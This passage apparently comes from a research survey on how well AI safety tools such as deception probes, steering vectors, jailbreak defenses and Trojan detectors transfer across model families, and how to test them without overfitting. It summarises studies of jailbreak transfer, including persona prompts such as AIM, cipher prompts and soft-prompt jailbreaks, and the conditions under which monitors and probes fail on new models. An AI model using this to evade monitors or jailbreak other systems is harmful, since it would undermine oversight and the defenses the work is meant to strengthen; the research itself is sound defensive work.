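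Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on part of each dataset. These scored at least 0.993 on the remaining examples in nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore did contain signals that separated honest from deceptive answers, and the standard probe missed them because of its training data. (Some of those signals may have been quirks of a single dataset, as the experiment with 29 datasets suggests.)

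Choosing the best pair of instructions for each dataset with hindsight raised the average to 0.797, while the best single pair, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception they want to catch and build a probe for it. A probe built for one kind may fail on a new model only because that model's test contains a different kind.

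### Is steerability a property of the dataset?

The best-known claim that data matter more than the model comes from research on steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as sycophancy to build and test steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They built new vectors for each model and chose the layer separately.

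They measured steerability using the difference between a model's scores for the answer that shows the behavior and the answer that doesn't. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the average difference. Steerability is the slope of that line. A slope of zero means that steering has no effect, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite of the intended effect.

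Datasets that were steerable in one model tended to be steerable in the other, and Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Steerability also varied greatly within datasets, and in several of them steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Part of the reason was trivial. Models could be easier to steer toward an answer labeled A than toward the same kind of answer labeled B, or the reverse, even though the researchers had randomized the labels when they built the steering vectors.

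Later work, including Bhattarai and Alhanai's, supports the claim that data matter a great deal. But two models are too few to show that the choice of model matters little, and Da Silva and colleagues found large differences between models when they tested up to 36 of them on the same tasks.

Steering can also work best on the same datasets in two models and still be much weaker in one of them. If steering were exactly half as effective on model B as on model A for every dataset, the correlation between the two models would be 1, but a developer who moved from A to B would lose half of the effect.

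The side effects of steering that Li and colleagues measured also followed the same pattern in most models but differed greatly in size. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, steering became less effective on average, and the drop was larger in Qwen than in Llama. The dataset may largely determine which behaviors are easy to steer, while the model determines how strongly steering works and how well it survives a new prompt.

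### The same method refitted on different models

Researchers can also isolate the model's contribution by training a new probe on each model with the same method and texts. Any remaining differences must then come from the models, apart from chance.

By this test, the model hardly matters for Sadhu and colleagues' detector. They refitted it on 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen lines, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Its AUROC on OmniCompliance was always between 0.948 and 0.964.

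That consistency is weak evidence about the models because the benchmark is too easy. A classifier that counts words and uses no language model reached 0.896. The detector also didn't need the rule it was supposed to apply. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each text and refitted the detector, its AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.955 on the smallest Llama model and changed by at most 0.004 on four others. The detector had learned to recognize descriptions that sound like violations, and any of these models could supply that signal. A flaw in the test can produce good results on every model, as with DoLa's faulty scoring formula.

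Sadhu and colleagues then wrote 800 cases that word counts can't solve. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Applying them to a dormant account with $2,500 breaks the rule if the account is retail but not if it is institutional. A second rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both answers. Every rule and every scenario therefore appears equally often with each answer, so a detector has to combine the rule with the scenario.

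The table shows the AUROC of refitted detectors on both benchmarks. For the crossed cases, it gives the best score reported for probes trained on those cases.

| Model | OmniCompliance | Crossed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.952 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.962 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.953 | 0.670 |

The three models differ by 0.01 on the easy benchmark and by 0.16 on the hard one, where the smallest model is at chance. A different type of probe worked best on each of the two larger models, so the gap between their scores may not come from the models alone. Llama-3.1-8B itself reached 0.849 on a sample of the hard cases when it could reason step by step, so the cases are solvable, but single-pass probes found only a weak signal.

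The model also matters for tasks that require knowledge, such as predicting the correct answer to MMLU questions, because a probe can't extract an answer that a small model doesn't encode. When Bakker and Louizos trained a separate probe on each of three Llama models, the AUROC rose from 68.2 with 1 billion parameters to 87.3 with 8 billion and 96.0 with 70 billion.

A low score on a small model is therefore not necessarily a sign of overfitting. If a probe developed on a 70-billion-parameter model scores 68 after refitting on the 1-billion-parameter one, the method may be sound and the smaller model may contain less for it to detect. This is another reason to compare a transferred tool's score with that of a tool built on the target model instead of with its own score on the development model.

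Changing the data, by contrast, reduced the performance of refitted detectors by similar amounts on different models. Sadhu and colleagues took the test that leaves out one of the 11 datasets and repeated it on two larger Llama models.

| Model | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on the other datasets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.849 | 0.728 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.098 |
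| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.869 | 0.758 | 0.111 |

Every model scored about 0.1 lower on the unfamiliar dataset, while the choice of model changed scores by no more than 0.033. All three models are from the Llama line, so the losses might differ more across families, but within this line a larger model did little to make up for missing kinds of training data.

Some differences between models still cannot be attributed to either the model or the data. Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether their detector could compare several answers to the same prompt and pick out those that followed instructions, such as a required format. It scored between 0.60 and 0.63 on four models but only 0.53 on Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had written its own answers, so Qwen's activations may carry less of the signal, or its good and bad answers may be harder to tell apart. Running all five models on one shared set of answers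 would distinguish the two explanations.

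## Which properties of a tool or a model predict transfer?

Developers can't collect labels and search for settings on every new model, so it would help to know in advance which tools are likely to transfer. Several properties of tools and models might predict this, but the evidence for them varies. In a few cases, researchers changed only the property in question. More often, the property is just correlated with successful transfer in some group of models. A few predictors are plausible but untested.

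### Text or activations

The best-supported predictor of frozen transfer is whether a tool works on text or on activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is about attacks, but its main argument applies to anything added to a model's activations, including a steering vector.

Two networks can compute the same function but store information in different coordinates. Suppose the first turns an input x into activations φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights Qᵀw compensate for the change of coordinates. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But adding the same vector δ to each network's activations changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), which is usually a different number.

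Suppose Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective push of its length on the first network. Then δ is as likely to move the second network the wrong way as the right way, and the average size of its effect there is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first network, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, this is 1.2%, so a steering vector copied between two such models would do almost nothing.

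To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, varying only the random seed. Changes to the pixels that fooled one classifier often fooled the others too. Changes to the activations of inner layers worked on the attacked classifier but rarely on the others, even when the researchers optimized them on seven classifiers at once. A different random seed was therefore enough to prevent most activation-level attacks from transferring.

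They found the same pattern in language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the prompt's token embeddings. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on an independently developed model of the same width. But they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model, fine-tuned to different degrees on three datasets.

Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. The average cosine between two models' activations on the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independent models. CKA, which compares how texts are arranged relative to each other and ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Two models can therefore arrange texts in nearly the same pattern while using unrelated coordinates. An activation-level tool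 copied without a map needs shared coordinates, but a fitted map or an anchored probe can work with only a shared pattern.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, calls geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism". This slightly overstates the evidence from language models, because the fine-tuned versions also shared most of their weights. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B are also a counterexample among safety tools, because they could use each other's safety vectors without a map.

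A tool that works on text won't necessarily transfer to other models. Gupta and colleagues optimized jailbreak strings on pairs of models that accept both text and images, and the strings' success rates on 14 other such models ranged from 0% to 100%. A self-reminder is also text, but its benefit depends on how the protected model reacts to it, whereas a guard model's verdict on a given prompt doesn't depend on the protected model.

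### Settings and their sensitivity

Each setting that developers choose on one model is another opportunity to overfit to it. A tool with few settings would therefore plausibly transfer better, but none of the studies described so far varied the number of settings and measured the effect on transfer.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Function vectors worked much better on new models after a search over settings, so their original settings were partly specific to the old models. But Chen and colleagues' agents used one small model to choose each alignment method from about 150 candidates, and the chosen methods still helped models from other families.

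A tool's sensitivity to its settings may matter more for transfer than the number of settings. In Gemma, for example, the choice of layer mattered far more for steering toward truthfulness than for detecting it. Developers can measure sensitivity on the development model alone by changing one setting at a time and recording how quickly the benefit falls. If it falls slowly, a slightly wrong setting on the next model should reduce the benefit only slightly. But low sensitivity can't help if the method doesn't suit the new model at all, as with DoLa on most of the models tested.

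### What the tool needs from the protected model

Defenses that rely on the protected model's tendency to refuse should do worse on models that rarely refuse. Self-reminders fit this prediction, while Gradient Cuff fits it only partly. The evidence is correlational because the models tested also differ in other ways.

Tools that detect a property may also transfer better than tools that change behavior, as Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of three models weakly suggests. Any such advantage requires a map between the models or retraining the tool on the new one. Both kinds of tool fail if someone copies the weights or the vector into unrelated coordinates.

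### Rankings and alarm thresholds

A detector's ranking of examples often transfers better than its alarm threshold. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 5% of them. If every score is 1 higher on the new model, the AUROC stays the same but the false alarm rate rises to 26%.

There is fairly strong evidence that thresholds transfer less well than AUROC. Tsatsos's probes raised more false alarms while their AUROC held up, and the same happened to Sadhu and colleagues' detector when only the data changed.

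Thresholds are also easier to repair than rankings. A developer can run harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate, without collecting examples of the rare behavior. This doesn't show how many cases the detector will catch, and it can't repair a detector that ranks the examples wrongly.

### Similar representations

So far, the predictors have mostly been properties of the tool, but the two models also matter. The largest study of how their similarity affects transfer is *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open models from three families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Angell (2026), one of the researchers, said in a talk that they applied each strategy to 313 harmful requests, which gave more than 10,000 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each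 prompt from every model. A language model judged whether the jailbreak had worked.

To measure similarity, the researchers ran about 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of one layer. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models count as similar if each prompt has many of the same neighbors in both. Unrelated models would share about one neighbor in 100 by chance. Like CKA, this measure is unaffected by rotations, and it works for models of different widths.

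The similarity of the two models and how reliably a jailbreak worked on the first model both predicted whether it would transfer. Angell described the correlation with similarity as loose, though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer. Prompts that ask the model to play a persona transferred far more often than prompts that disguise the request with a cipher.

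Models from the same family tended to be more similar, so shared training data could explain both the similarity and the transfer. The researchers therefore tried to change the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the smaller model, the student, on the larger model's answers to harmless prompts. They used no jailbreaks but included refusals of harmful requests, written by the student, because its safety training would otherwise have broken down, according to Angell.

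Similarity rose quickly and then leveled off. In the pair with a Gemma 2 teacher and a Qwen2.5-14B student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Both the original 33 jailbreak strategies and nonsense strings optimized on the student then transferred more often from the student to the teacher. For the nonsense strings, the increase was marginal in the smallest pair and around 50% or more in the larger pairs.

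This is much better evidence than a correlation, but besides raising the similarity, the training changed how the students wrote and what they refused. The rise in transfer also didn't closely follow the rise in similarity.

The study's measure of transfer adds another complication because it counts only jailbreaks that are strong on the student. If training makes the student resistant to a jailbreak that never worked on the teacher, that jailbreak drops out of the calculation and the transfer rate rises, even though the teacher is no easier to attack.

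### From attacks to defenses

Resistance to a jailbreak can apparently pass from one model to another, just as vulnerability can. AIM, a well-known jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story, worked very well on Qwen2.5-7B and poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Llama's answers, the Qwen model began to refuse it.

Angell presented AIM as a qualitative example. AIM had the largest gap in success between models, so it isn't representative of the 33 strategies. The refusals in the training data may also have contributed. To separate their effect from Llama's influence, the researchers could train another copy of Qwen on its own harmless answers and the same refusals.

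The result about strength probably does apply to defenses, because it follows from the arithmetic of selection. In the earlier invented example, a configuration keeps on average 36% of its advantage on a new family. One that is 10 points better than average on the development model should therefore be 3.6 points better on a new family, and one that is 5 points better should be 1.8 points better. A stronger result on one model still predicts a better result on a new family, even though most of the advantage disappears.

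Similarity is harder to carry over. A listener at Angell's talk suggested comparing a Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would have almost the same activations on harmless prompts, so the similarity measure would rate them as nearly identical, but their refusal behavior would be very different. A self-reminder might work well on one and do nothing on the other. Angell accepted that one could construct such a case.

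The most direct evidence on monitors is also discouraging. The similarity of two models' anchor angles barely predicted how well Bakker and Louizos's safety probes transferred. They had only six models, so there may have been too little variation to show a clear pattern. But their anchored probes depend on this kind of similarity, so a pattern should have been easier to find.

An attacker can try hundreds of prompts on the target and needs only one to work, so a modest increase in the average success rate is valuable. But a defense has to work on nearly every prompt, and a similarity score that predicts its average benefit may not predict its worst failures.

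### Similar behavior

Comparing activations requires access to them, which closed models don't allow. Helm and colleagues instead compare what models write. Besides choosing defenses, they use the comparison to predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks. It works as follows:

1. Give every model the same m prompts.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, so that similar answers get similar vectors.
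3. For each prompt j, measure the distance d_j between two models' answers. The distance between the models is D = √((d₁² + … + d_m²)/m).
4. Place all the models as points in a space with a few dimensions, usually eight, so that the distances between points match D as closely as possible.

If two models' answers to two prompts are 0.6 and 0.8 apart, for example, D is √((0.36 + 0.64)/2) = 0.71.

The study collected answers from 82 models and used 79 for the predictions, because three had too many errors. The number of providers is given as 20 or 24, depending on the version and passage, and the full list of 82 models includes 24. A provider is a broader category than a model family, since Google's Gemini and Gemma models count as one provider.

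The method predicts how often jailbreaks succeed on a new model from the known rates of models close to it. Helm and colleagues compared this prediction with the average of all known models, the average of the same provider's models, and a direct estimate from the new model's answers to the same few prompts. They also combined the prediction from nearby models with the direct estimate. In each of 200 rounds, they treated 50 models as known and predicted the rates of the other 29.

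The table shows the average error minus that of the direct estimate, in percentage points of attack success. Negative numbers mean a better prediction.

| Prompts given to the new model | Neighbors only | Neighbors and direct estimate combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| 10 | +0.6 | −2.2 |
| 50 | +4.7 | −0.2 |

With five prompts, the new model's neighbors help a great deal because the direct estimate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. With 50 prompts, testing the model directly is clearly better than relying on its neighbors, and combining the two adds almost nothing.

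Helm and colleagues emphasize that the combination can identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with about 98% fewer prompts than a full evaluation. With 50 prompts, it scored 0.94 on a measure where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking 1. But the direct estimate does about as well with 50 prompts, so most of the reduction in prompts comes from using a sample, not from comparing the model with others.

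More surprisingly, harmless prompts were about as useful for placing the models as a typical category of harmful prompts. Ordinary answers evidently contain information about a model's vulnerability, which is consistent with the result for activations on harmless prompts.

The study also tested using behavioral similarity to choose among the refusal examples described earlier, each optimized as a defense on one of 23 development models. With the judge that looks for refusal phrases, the example from the development model nearest in behavior reduced attack success by 4.1 points more than one from the same provider, and by 3.8 points more than one from a random development model. An earlier version of the paper reports a 2-point advantage over the same-provider example.

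These gains are small compared with the 28.6 points achieved by an example from the same provider. With a language model as judge, the gain over the same provider was only about 0.9 points. The result also depends on the number of dimensions in the space. Two dimensions worked best for the first judge, and Helm and colleagues selected that number without using the target being tested. With the eight dimensions used elsewhere in the study, the gain over the same provider fell to 2.0 points with the first judge and 0.7 with the second, and neither gain was statistically significant.

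On the 15 targets that received every development model's example, using the nearest model's example lowered attack success by 27.6 points. Using the single best example for all 15 would have lowered it by 28.2 points. Nobody could have known in advance which example was best, but the small difference suggests that finding one generally good defense may be as useful as matching defenses to models.

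The researchers also found that three well-chosen development models gave 93% of the benefit of all 23. However, unoptimized examples already provided most of that benefit, and the models were fairly similar, with 67 of the 82 in a single cluster.

Behavioral similarity therefore predicts transfer weakly for this kind of defense. Helm and colleagues note that the result may not extend to other kinds of defense, and a probe or steering vector could easily fail on a model that writes similar answers but has different internal coordinates.

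### How the predictors compare

The target model's competence at the task may also predict transfer. It strongly predicted the transfer of Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes, but those probes may have only detected which answer the model was about to choose. Competence can't be sufficient for transfer, because a model may contain the relevant information in a form that the transferred probe can't decode.

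Whether two models belong to the same family helps somewhat in predicting transfer, but less than one might expect. Combining several properties doesn't predict it well either, since Duan's predictor of staleness was hardly better than a table of past averages when applied to a new model.

| Predictor of good transfer | Type of support | Main evidence | Counterexample or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
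| The tool works on text, not activations | Experimental for frozen transfer, with a proof for an idealized case | Gupta and colleagues' classifiers differed only in random seed, and activation-level attacks rarely transferred | Two Qwen2.5 models could use each other's safety vectors, while many jailbreak strings fail on other models |
| Few settings chosen on the development model | Plausible | Function vectors did much better after a new search for settings | Methods chosen from about 150 candidates on one model helped other families |
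| The tool doesn't rely on the model's own refusals | Correlational | Self-reminders did little for the less resistant small models | Gradient Cuff missed no harmful requests in Bengali on Vicuna but 14.9% on Llama 3 |
| The tool detects a property and doesn't change behavior | Correlational and weak | Steering kept less of its effect than probing in 11 of 12 cases | Frozen mathematics probes failed on GPT-OSS, while a safety vector worked on another Qwen model |
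| Only the ranking has to carry over, not the threshold | Experimental for new data, observational for new models | False alarms rose while AUROC stayed high | A probe trained on Mistral ranked Llama's responses worse than chance |
| Similar representations | Correlational for tools, with an intervention for attacks | Training a student on a teacher's harmless answers increased jailbreak transfer | The correlation with the transfer of safety probes was only 0.15 |
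| Similar behavior | Correlational | Refusal examples from the nearest model did slightly better in Helm and colleagues' test | One example for all 15 targets would have done as well |
| A target that is competent at the task | Correlational, with another possible explanation | Trivia probes transferred best to models that answered well | A new probe could read mathematical correctness in GPT-OSS (78.5 to 78.7), but frozen probes scored at most 53.1 |
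| Same family or provider | Correlational and weak | Safety probes averaged 84.9 within families and 80.8 between them | Refusal examples from the same provider did no better than those from random development models |

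## Which development practices guard against overfitting?

None of these predictors is reliable enough to replace a test on other model families. How much developers can learn from such a test depends on when they bring in the other families and what they can still change afterwards.

### A protocol for held-out families

Machine-learning researchers routinely divide their data into one part for training, one for choosing between versions and one for the final test. Developers of safety tools can divide model families in the same way:

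1. List the available families and group those that are closely related, such as two families trained on the same teacher's answers. Assign whole groups to development, validation or testing.
2. Write down what the final test will measure, which models will count, and how far the tool may adapt to each new model.
3. Try out ideas freely on the development families. Take a short list of candidates to the validation families, and keep the one with the best average or the best worst case there.
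4. Give the baseline, a simpler competing tool, the same number of trials on the same families.
5. Freeze the tool, its settings and its alarm threshold. If the threshold has to differ between models, freeze the rule for setting it, such as allowing 5% false alarms on a fixed set of harmless prompts.
6. Run the tool and the baseline on the test families. Publish the result for every model, along with the mean and the worst case.
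7. State whether the result is frozen transfer, refitting or retuning. If anyone changes the tool in response to the results, the test families become development families, and the next version needs new ones.

The rule for which models to include can affect the result. Bakker and Louizos screened candidate models before their mathematics experiment because several solved too few problems to train and test a probe reliably. That was sensible, but transferred probes may also be most likely to fail on weak models. An average over the remaining models could therefore be too favorable, and readers need to know about the screening.

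Unequal tuning can create a false advantage. In the earlier invented example, the best of 20 configurations looked 9.3 points better than the average one. A developer who tried 20 versions of a new tool and one version of an equally good baseline could expect to find the same 9.3-point advantage.

### An example with six families

Suppose a developer with access to six unrelated model families, A to F, wants to build a probe that detects unsafe answers. The developer uses A and B for development, C and D for validation, and E and F for the final test. The developer plans to claim that the probe works after refitting, meaning that users train it on 500 labeled answers from their own model, with settings fixed in advance.

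The developer tries 20 combinations of settings on A and B and keeps the three best, which differ in how deep in the model the probe reads. The table shows invented AUROC scores for these three.

| Depth | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A depth of 40% looks best on A and B alone, but a depth of 60% has both the best average and the best worst case on C and D, so the developer freezes the depth at 60%. The developer puts the baseline, a classifier that reads only the text of the answers, through the same steps, then tests both tools on a small and a large model from each test family.

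| Test model | Refitted probe | Refitted baseline | Retuned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, small | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| E, large | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| F, small | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| F, large | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

If the developer had tested only on family E, they would have reported a clear success. Over all four models, the refitted probe averages 0.80 and the baseline 0.82. The probe's worst score is 0.68, compared with 0.79 for the baseline. Someone using a model from family F would be better off with the baseline, and the mean alone wouldn't show how much better.

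The last column helps explain the failure. The probe does well on F after a new search for settings, so the model's activations contain the signal and the frozen settings were wrong for this family. This result comes from retuning, so it doesn't support the original claim. A fair comparison would need a new search for the baseline too. If the developer now changes the rule for choosing the depth, F becomes a development family.

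Even if the probe had passed on both test families, the evidence would have been limited. A tool that works on 70% of families would pass two independent tests 49% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that a tool fails on fewer than 30% of families, the developer would need to test it on nine independent families without a failure. To conclude that it fails on fewer than 10%, the developer would need 29 families.

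### Rotating models within one pool

Researchers with few models often rotate them, testing the tool on each model in turn after developing it on the others. This uses a small pool efficiently and keeps the test model's labels out of the tool's training. But the researchers see the results for every model, and they can use those results to choose the method, its settings and how they report it. If they do, every model has influenced the design of the method, even though each was held out from training once.

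If the researcher in the invented example picked the configuration with the best average over all six families in a rotation, it would look 6.4 points better than the average of the 20 configurations, and 4.9 of those points would carry over to a seventh family. With development on one model, only 3.4 of 9.3 points carried over. Rotation is therefore much better, but it still somewhat overstates the improvement.

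A model family introduced after all development decisions have been made can't have influenced them. It may also differ from the families in the development pool in ways that they don't differ from each other. For example, Bakker and Louizos's mathematics pool contained no mixture-of-experts model, so rotation within the pool couldn't have tested the probes on one. The probes later failed on GPT-OSS, which is a mixture-of-experts model, though perhaps for other reasons.

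### Random rewards that helped only some models

Testing a tool on a larger model from the same family shows whether the tool still works at another size, but it provides little evidence about other families. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from research on mathematical reasoning. They trained ten models with reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's answers so that it gives similar answers more often. The reward normally goes to correct answers, but they also tried rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, including random ones.

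Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding a particular kind of wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Random or incorrect rewards also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but they rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and made some of them worse.

The smaller Qwen models gained less from random rewards, but models in the same family generally showed similar trends. Someone who repeated the experiment with other rewards on several sizes of Qwen would have become more confident in a result that doesn't hold for the other families. Shao and colleagues also tried two training methods that other researchers had studied mainly on Qwen models. One uses the model's own majority answers as labels, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently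 on Qwen models but often brought no gain on models from other families.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python-like code in 65% of its answers before training, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, even a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

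Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms. In a revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far a single training update can change the model. They show that clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the training leads Qwen models to retrieve memorized answers.

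Some of the original results are consistent with memorization. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) presents a model of how spurious rewards can help even when a model hasn't seen the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2 7B exactly the same answers and the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, although the first version had been trained on 3,896 billion tokens and the second on only 5 billion more. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves, not from which answers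 happened to receive a reward. A test report should therefore name the exact version of each model, not just its family.

Model families also differ in how well they tolerate faulty rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for some training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on the competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed with only 30% reversed.

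The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on diverse model families and including spurious rewards as a control. Developers of safety tools can use similar controls, such as a random steering vector or a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the control works nearly as well as the tool, the tool's intended mechanism contributes little to its score. Testing more models from the same family without a control won't reveal this.

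### Families with shared ancestry

Models from different companies can still be related, either because they learned from the same web pages or because one trained on the other's answers. The Llama and Qwen reasoning models in Tsatsos's study, for instance, learned from the same R1 examples. A developer who builds a probe on the Qwen version and tests it on the Llama version is therefore testing it on a different family, but not on a model with a different teacher.

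Shao and colleagues suspect that models in the same family respond alike because their pretraining data is similar. If so, two families with much the same data could also respond alike. Training on another model's outputs can give a model unusual internals too. Da Silva and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained this way, behaved very differently from the other models they examined. When they read next-word predictions from its early layers, as if each were the last layer, the most likely word already had a probability of nearly 1.

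Related families provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the results on any two of n families have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average over this many independent families:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading language models used as judges of other models' answers. The judges made many of the same mistakes, so their nine votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. If results for a safety tool were equally correlated across families, six families would be equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of families could be equivalent to more than 2.3. The correlation for safety tools may be lower, but adding families with a common origin will always help less than adding the same number of independent ones.

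### Lessons from Transformer design

Researchers who design language models faced a similar problem several years earlier. Nearly all language models use the Transformer architecture, and many papers have proposed modifications to improve it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of these modifications in one codebase, trained a model with each using the same settings, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

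The modifications that did help were mostly minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that the researchers used for their test. That last group resembles overfitting to a development model, with a codebase in place of the model. Faulty reimplementation could also explain the results, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations. Six replied, and all confirmed that the work was correct.

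Poor settings might also have been to blame. Narang and colleagues checked this for one modification, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 more configurations. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best was still worse than the ordinary Transformer. They recommend trying a new modification in several unrelated codebases and on varied tasks, keeping the settings fixed as far as possible, and reporting the average and spread over repeated runs.

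Some modifications did transfer. RMS normalization helped in this study and is now standard in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Two closely related activation functions, SwiGLU and GeGLU, also helped. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use GeGLU.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds. Its average score on 12 benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so they concluded that a gain of less than about 0.5 points could be luck. With 19 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 62%. After correcting for this, they found only two significant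 improvements.

The researchers then increased the model size to 3 billion parameters. One of the two successful modifications made training break down with all three random seeds. Seven other modifications that had looked helpful at the smaller size still did, but their ranking changed so much that the small models were a poor guide to which would help most. Testing on a larger model can therefore reveal failures that don't appear in a small one. But all the models had the same Llama-style design and training data, so the study provides no evidence about transfer to other families.

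### Detectors tested on hidden models

The TrojAI program, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, is a closer parallel to AI safety tools. It aimed to detect Trojans, hidden backdoors that make a model misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger. The detectors had to decide whether a whole model contained a Trojan, so the training and test examples were models.

In TrojAI, teams developed their detectors on published models and submitted them to evaluators, who ran them on a hidden test set and ran the best ones on a second hidden set, the holdout set. The evaluators later used these sets to look for overfitting in one of the image classification rounds, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

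The detectors often did better on the training models than on either hidden set (test or holdout), which indicates some overfitting. One team made three early submissions that did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets. None of the teams examined did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that they had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

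The evaluators also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. Secret test models had exposed overfitting to individual models, but they couldn't expose specialization in one round's kind of model because they came from the same round. Similarly, testing a tool developed on Llama models on a secret Llama model doesn't show whether it works on another family.

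### Development panels in current safety research

Da Silva and colleagues, who studied up to 36 models, call for rigorous evaluation on a wide range of models and tasks. They note that even small differences between models can lead to very different behavior, and that many steering methods grew out of interpretability findings shared in blog posts with little formal evaluation. Their study shows the value of this advice but came after the methods had spread. Testing on a panel of models can help earlier if developers do it while building a tool.

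A benchmark from September 2026 does this for test questions. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generate new questions about safety, false statements, excessive refusal and privacy. They divide models into three panels, with no model in more than one:

- The steering panel consists of small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. While the questions are still in development, its answers show which ones are too easy or fail to distinguish between models.
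- The evaluation panel consists of other models from the same three families. Its answers determine which questions enter the benchmark.
- The testing panel produces the published ranking. It includes GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, but also newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

The testing panel therefore includes both models from held-out families and new models from the development families. Results are available for each model, so readers can separate the two groups.

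Deniz and colleagues also checked whether the choice of steering panel mattered. They replaced the three small open models with small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and generated the safety questions again. The new panel refused 77% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 59% for the old one. The final rankings from the two panels still agreed on the order of about 96% of model pairs, and about 98% for questions about facts.

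The benchmark evidently doesn't depend much on which models give feedback during development. But this experiment apparently kept the same evaluation panel, which makes the final decision on the questions, so it can't show whether a different panel would have changed the ranking.

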